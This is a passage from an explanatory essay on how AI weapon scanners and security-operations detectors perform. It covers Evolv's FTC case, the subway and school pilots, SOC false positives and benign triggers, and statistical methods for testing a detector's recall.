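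After the stabbing, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. This presumably means that the scanner flagged half of the people who carried no weapon, because if only half of the alerts were false, the other half would have been real weapons, which would be extraordinary for a school. At those rates, a school with 1,000 students would have gone from about 250 unnecessary searches each morning to about 500.

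Every detector with an adjustable threshold has a trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. An Evolv brochure lists seven sensitivity levels, A to G, that customers can choose from. The FTC alleged that no level delivered what the company had promised. In Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and the settings that detected them more reliably caused too many false alarms to save much labour. In 2023 Evolv added a setting meant to find more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made screening more like using an ordinary metal detector.

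Customers could not rely on the outside testing that Evolv advertised either. The company cited a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party", but the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped the centre design the experiment and worked with it to remove negative findings from the report. In 2022 the BBC described a private report by the same centre in which Express missed large knives 42% of the time, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the BBC later found Evolv's claims of testing and approval by the UK government to be untrue as well.

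### The subway and Baltimore pilots

In the summer of 2024, New York City began testing Evolv scanners in its subway. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect whether someone was carrying a gun. The police published the results in a four-sentence statement. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false positives. CBS News reports that they recovered 12 knives and no guns.

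Baltimore's school district tried the scanners in six schools. Baltimore Fishbowl reports about 73,000 scans, 17,500 alerts and ten weapons. It says 1% of alerts led to a weapon, but ten out of 17,500 is 0.06%. The table assumes that each knife in the subway caused one alert.

| | New York subway | Baltimore schools |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | about 73,000 |
| Alerts | 130 | about 17,500 |
| Weapons found | 12 knives | 10 |
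| Share of scans that raised an alert | 4.7% | 24% |
| Precision | 9.2% | 0.06% |
| Recall | unknown | unknown |

The alert rates differ by a factor of five, although both customers used Evolv scanners. Students carry more laptops and water bottles than most subway riders, and the two customers may have chosen different sensitivity levels. A false alarm rate measured in one place therefore does not reliably predict the rate in another.

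Baltimore's district later signed a four-year contract for $5.5 million. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* reports that the scanners found no guns in the following school year and one BB gun in the next, up to the date of a city council hearing. At the hearing, the district said about 14,000 students entered each morning and about 30% of entries triggered alerts. That would be about 4,200 alerts a day, mostly for items such as glasses cases, laptops and water bottles.

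The subway pilot, which critics called a failure because it found no guns, is weak evidence of how well the scanners detect them. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be about a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 scans included one, and even a perfect scanner would then find nothing. The pilot was also very small. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that Evolv advertises a capacity of up to 3,600 people an hour, so one scanner at full speed could have done all the scans in 46 minutes.

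The police also did not say how many riders refused to be searched, how long each scan took or how many officers the scanners needed. amNewYork points out that it is unclear whether the false alarms were for supposed knives or guns. Above all, the published figures cannot show how many weapons the scanners missed.

### What the scanner may have learned

These records are good evidence that Express often flagged harmless objects and sometimes missed weapons, but they do not show what distinction its software had learned. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the complaint calls the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and can be set off by harmless metal objects.

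That passage establishes a limit of the sensor, but software that receives signals only from metal could still learn to distinguish a pistol from a laptop by size and shape. At least three explanations fit a scanner that flags laptops and misses knives:

- The software mostly responds to the amount of metal, so a laptop counts for more than a thin blade.
- The software has learned the shapes of weapons, but the signal from a small knife is too weak or too similar to that of other objects.
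- The software can tell the objects apart reasonably well, but the customer chose a threshold that lets many knives through.

Only the first explanation would be a shortcut in the sense used for the malware and traffic detectors. An intervention test could help distinguish the explanations. A tester could carry a knife through the scanner, then a block of the same metal and weight, and repeat both passes at each sensitivity level and with the objects in different positions. If the scanner gave the knife and the block similar scores every time, the first explanation would become more likely. Neither the announcement nor Ferguson's statement describes such a test. The FTC did not need one because it only had to dispute Evolv's promises.

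### Evolv's reply and later results

Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024).

This is partly right, because the settlement restricts what Evolv may claim but does not stop it from selling the scanners. No court weighed the evidence, so the FTC's claims remain allegations. But the alleged misses and false alarms concern the scanners' effectiveness, and Ferguson describes the first count of the complaint as concerning false and unsupported claims about that effectiveness.

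The settlement required no payment. Evolv had to let schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, except schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. By Evolv's count, this affected about 237 of its 5,323 units. Utica had already replaced its scanners with metal detectors, but many other customers stayed. The company gained 70 more customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

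Express does find some weapons. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that police in Texas charged a student after an Evolv system detected a firearm. The school district in Gwinnett County, Georgia, found two handguns and 57 knives during part of the 2025–26 school year, according to WSB-TV's *Gwinnett County completes weapons detector rollout in middle and high schools* (2026). The report does not say that the scanners found all of them. One middle school there gets 2,100 students through three scanners in about 20 minutes, which supports Evolv's argument that the scanners keep queues short.

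Evolv also claims to have "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, but that count alone does not show what share of weapons the scanners caught. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports little to no empirical evidence that weapons detectors from Evolv or its rivals have prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. Scanners might also deter people from bringing weapons, which would lower the number found, but these counts cannot show whether that happens.

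### How SOC analysts see their alarms

SOCs also have detectors that raise far more alarms than there are attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in SOCs, followed by interviews with 21 practitioners. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that people had to check the alarms by hand.

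In the interviews, practitioners attributed most of these false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the event the rule describes really happened, but for a legitimate reason. For example, a rule might raise an alarm whenever someone creates ten administrator accounts within an hour. If the IT department does this while setting up a new office, the rule has worked as written, but the analyst still has to find out that nothing is wrong.

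Benign triggers, which are alarms set off by real but harmless activity, complicate the false-positive rate. An alarm about accounts created in bulk for a new office is correct if the detector's job is to find bulk account creation, but false if its job is to find attackers. Better training data may not help the detector distinguish this activity from an attack, because the logs don't record the new office. In one security operations centre whose network alerts researchers collected from 2018 to 2022, 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, 27% were attempted attacks that did not succeed, and only 0.01% were connected to true attacks.

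For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners in different roles about how they judge machine-learning tools. Most wanted to use machine learning alongside hand-written rules rather than in place of them. They found its output hard to reason about, but did not always find rules easier to interpret. They saw some value in using explanations to check a model and understand an event, but existing explanation methods did not fit well with the work they had to do next.

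Only a few of these practitioners considered resistance to manipulation a key factor when choosing a tool, although attackers can manipulate a detector, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus model. Both studies have small samples, so they are better evidence of which kinds of problem occur than of how common each is.

Security vendors have published surveys with many more respondents. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey of hundreds of security professionals by Vectra, which sells threat detection. Respondents complained that false positives were causing burnout and missed threats. Stamus Networks, another vendor, says that false positives have reached "crisis levels", based on a 2025 SANS survey it sponsored. Both companies benefit if customers are unhappy with their current tools. The complaints match what Alahmadi and colleagues heard, but opinion surveys cannot measure how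 many attacks a team misses.

### Detectors that are off, broken or ignored

People usually complain about false alarms, but a detector that has stopped working produces no alerts, which looks the same as a quiet network. Suppose a security operations centre has a rule that searches the logs every five minutes for a certain program name in a field called "process". A software update renames the field to "process_name". The rule still runs on schedule and reports no error, but it can no longer match anything.

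In 2017, attackers spent 76 days in the systems of Equifax, a US credit bureau, according to the House Oversight Committee's 2018 report. The device that should have inspected the relevant traffic had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate, they noticed suspicious traffic immediately.

Weapon detectors can have similar gaps. In January 2025, a student shot two classmates, one fatally, and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had software from Omnilert that searches camera footage for visible guns. Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not shown the gun in view of any camera running the software. The model may never have received an image of the gun, in which case its accuracy on test images made no difference. Omnilert has since recommended running the software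 on every eligible camera.

Sometimes people switch a detector off because of its false alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that did this after CurvePoint's Wi-AI kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, so errors were to be expected. Switching off a poor detector can be sensible, as long as everyone who relies on it knows it is off.

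A correct alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 2013, the retailer Target did not respond to warnings from its security software while attackers were stealing about 40 million card numbers. According to press reports, its staff had also turned off the software's option to delete malware automatically.

In April 2025, two men got past security at the Melbourne Cricket Ground with guns. Melbourne Cricket Club's *Statement* (2025) says that the screening units had identified "items of concern" and blames the manual search that followed. University of Melbourne's *Do we need a Martyn’s Law for venue security in Australia?* warns that frequent false alarms can tire the staff who do these searches and lead them to assume that flagged items are harmless. If so, raising a scanner's sensitivity could help it flag more weapons but cause staff to let more through overall. The club did not say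 whether false alarms had affected the search in Melbourne.

### Staging harmless attacks

The most direct way to test a detector in service is to stage a harmless attack on the live system. A security operations centre might have a tester create a new administrator account, copy a large file to an outside server that the company owns, or put the EICAR test file on an employee's computer. At a school entrance, a tester could carry an inert training gun in a backpack. The tester records the time of each action and checks whether the detector raised an alert, whether the alert reached the queue, and whether somebody responded correctly.

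A staged attack tests the whole chain from sensor to response, so it could have exposed the failures at Equifax and in Melbourne. It also provides a known number of threats from which to calculate recall, which the subway pilot lacked. But it can create a new shortcut. If testers always use the same tool, a vendor or an analyst can write a rule that recognises the tool's name, and the detector will pass every test without recognising the technique. Staff who expect a test may also search more carefully than usual. Testers can reduce both problems by varying their tools and not announcing the date.

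The number of tests matters as well. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of such attacks that the detector fails to flag. If the tests are independent, the probability that it catches all $n$ of them is $(1-m)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

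For 30 attacks, $m$ is 9.5%, so a detector that misses nearly one attack in ten would still catch all 30 about 5% of the time.

| Test attacks, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the detector misses just one of the 30, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent sample of the attacks the tester wants to know about. Carrying one knife through a scanner 30 times in the same pocket shows only whether the scanner responds consistently to that knife. Using 30 different knives in different bags would better measure how well the scanner detects knives, but it would not measure how well it detects guns. Attackers also choose methods they expect to work, so the real miss rate can be much higher than the rate in the tests.

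### Checking what the detector let through

Another test is to examine a random sample of the cases that the detector did not flag. In the New York pilot, the scanners raised no alert on about 2,619 scans. Suppose the police had thoroughly searched the riders in 300 of these scans, chosen at random, and found no weapons. At 95% confidence, up to 24 of the 2,619 could still have involved a rider carrying one. The scanners found 12 knives, so their recall could have been as low as a third.

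Random samples work even less well in a SOC, where a million events may include only one missed attack. To show that fewer than one unflagged event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, analysts would have to examine about 30,000 unflagged events and find no attacks. They are more likely to find missed attacks if they sample events that scored just below the alert threshold or that involve important accounts, but the result then applies only to those events.

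A security operations centre that wants to replace a detector can run the new one beside the old one for a few weeks, without acting on the new detector's alerts, and examine what each flags.

| Flagged by | Events | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 250 | 20 |
| Old detector only | 150 | 2 |
| New detector only | 50 | 10 |

The new detector found 30 attacks with 300 alerts, and the old one found 22 with 400. The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of attacks. The old detector caught 20 of the new one's 30 attacks, or two thirds. If it caught the same share of all attacks, there were 22 ÷ ⅔ = 33, including one that neither detector found. This estimate is valid only if the detectors miss attacks independently. Detectors that learned from similar data or read the same incomplete logs tend to miss the same attacks, in which case the true number could be much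 higher.

These comparisons are of little use if the detectors are not receiving all the data. A SOC can record how many events each source normally sends per hour and raise an alert when the number drops. This would reveal a server that has stopped sending logs, but not the renamed field, because renaming a field does not change the number of events. To catch that fault, the SOC can regularly generate a harmless event that should trigger the rule and check that an alert arrives. A school with gun-detection cameras can run the same kind of test outside school hours by holding a replica gun in front of each camera.
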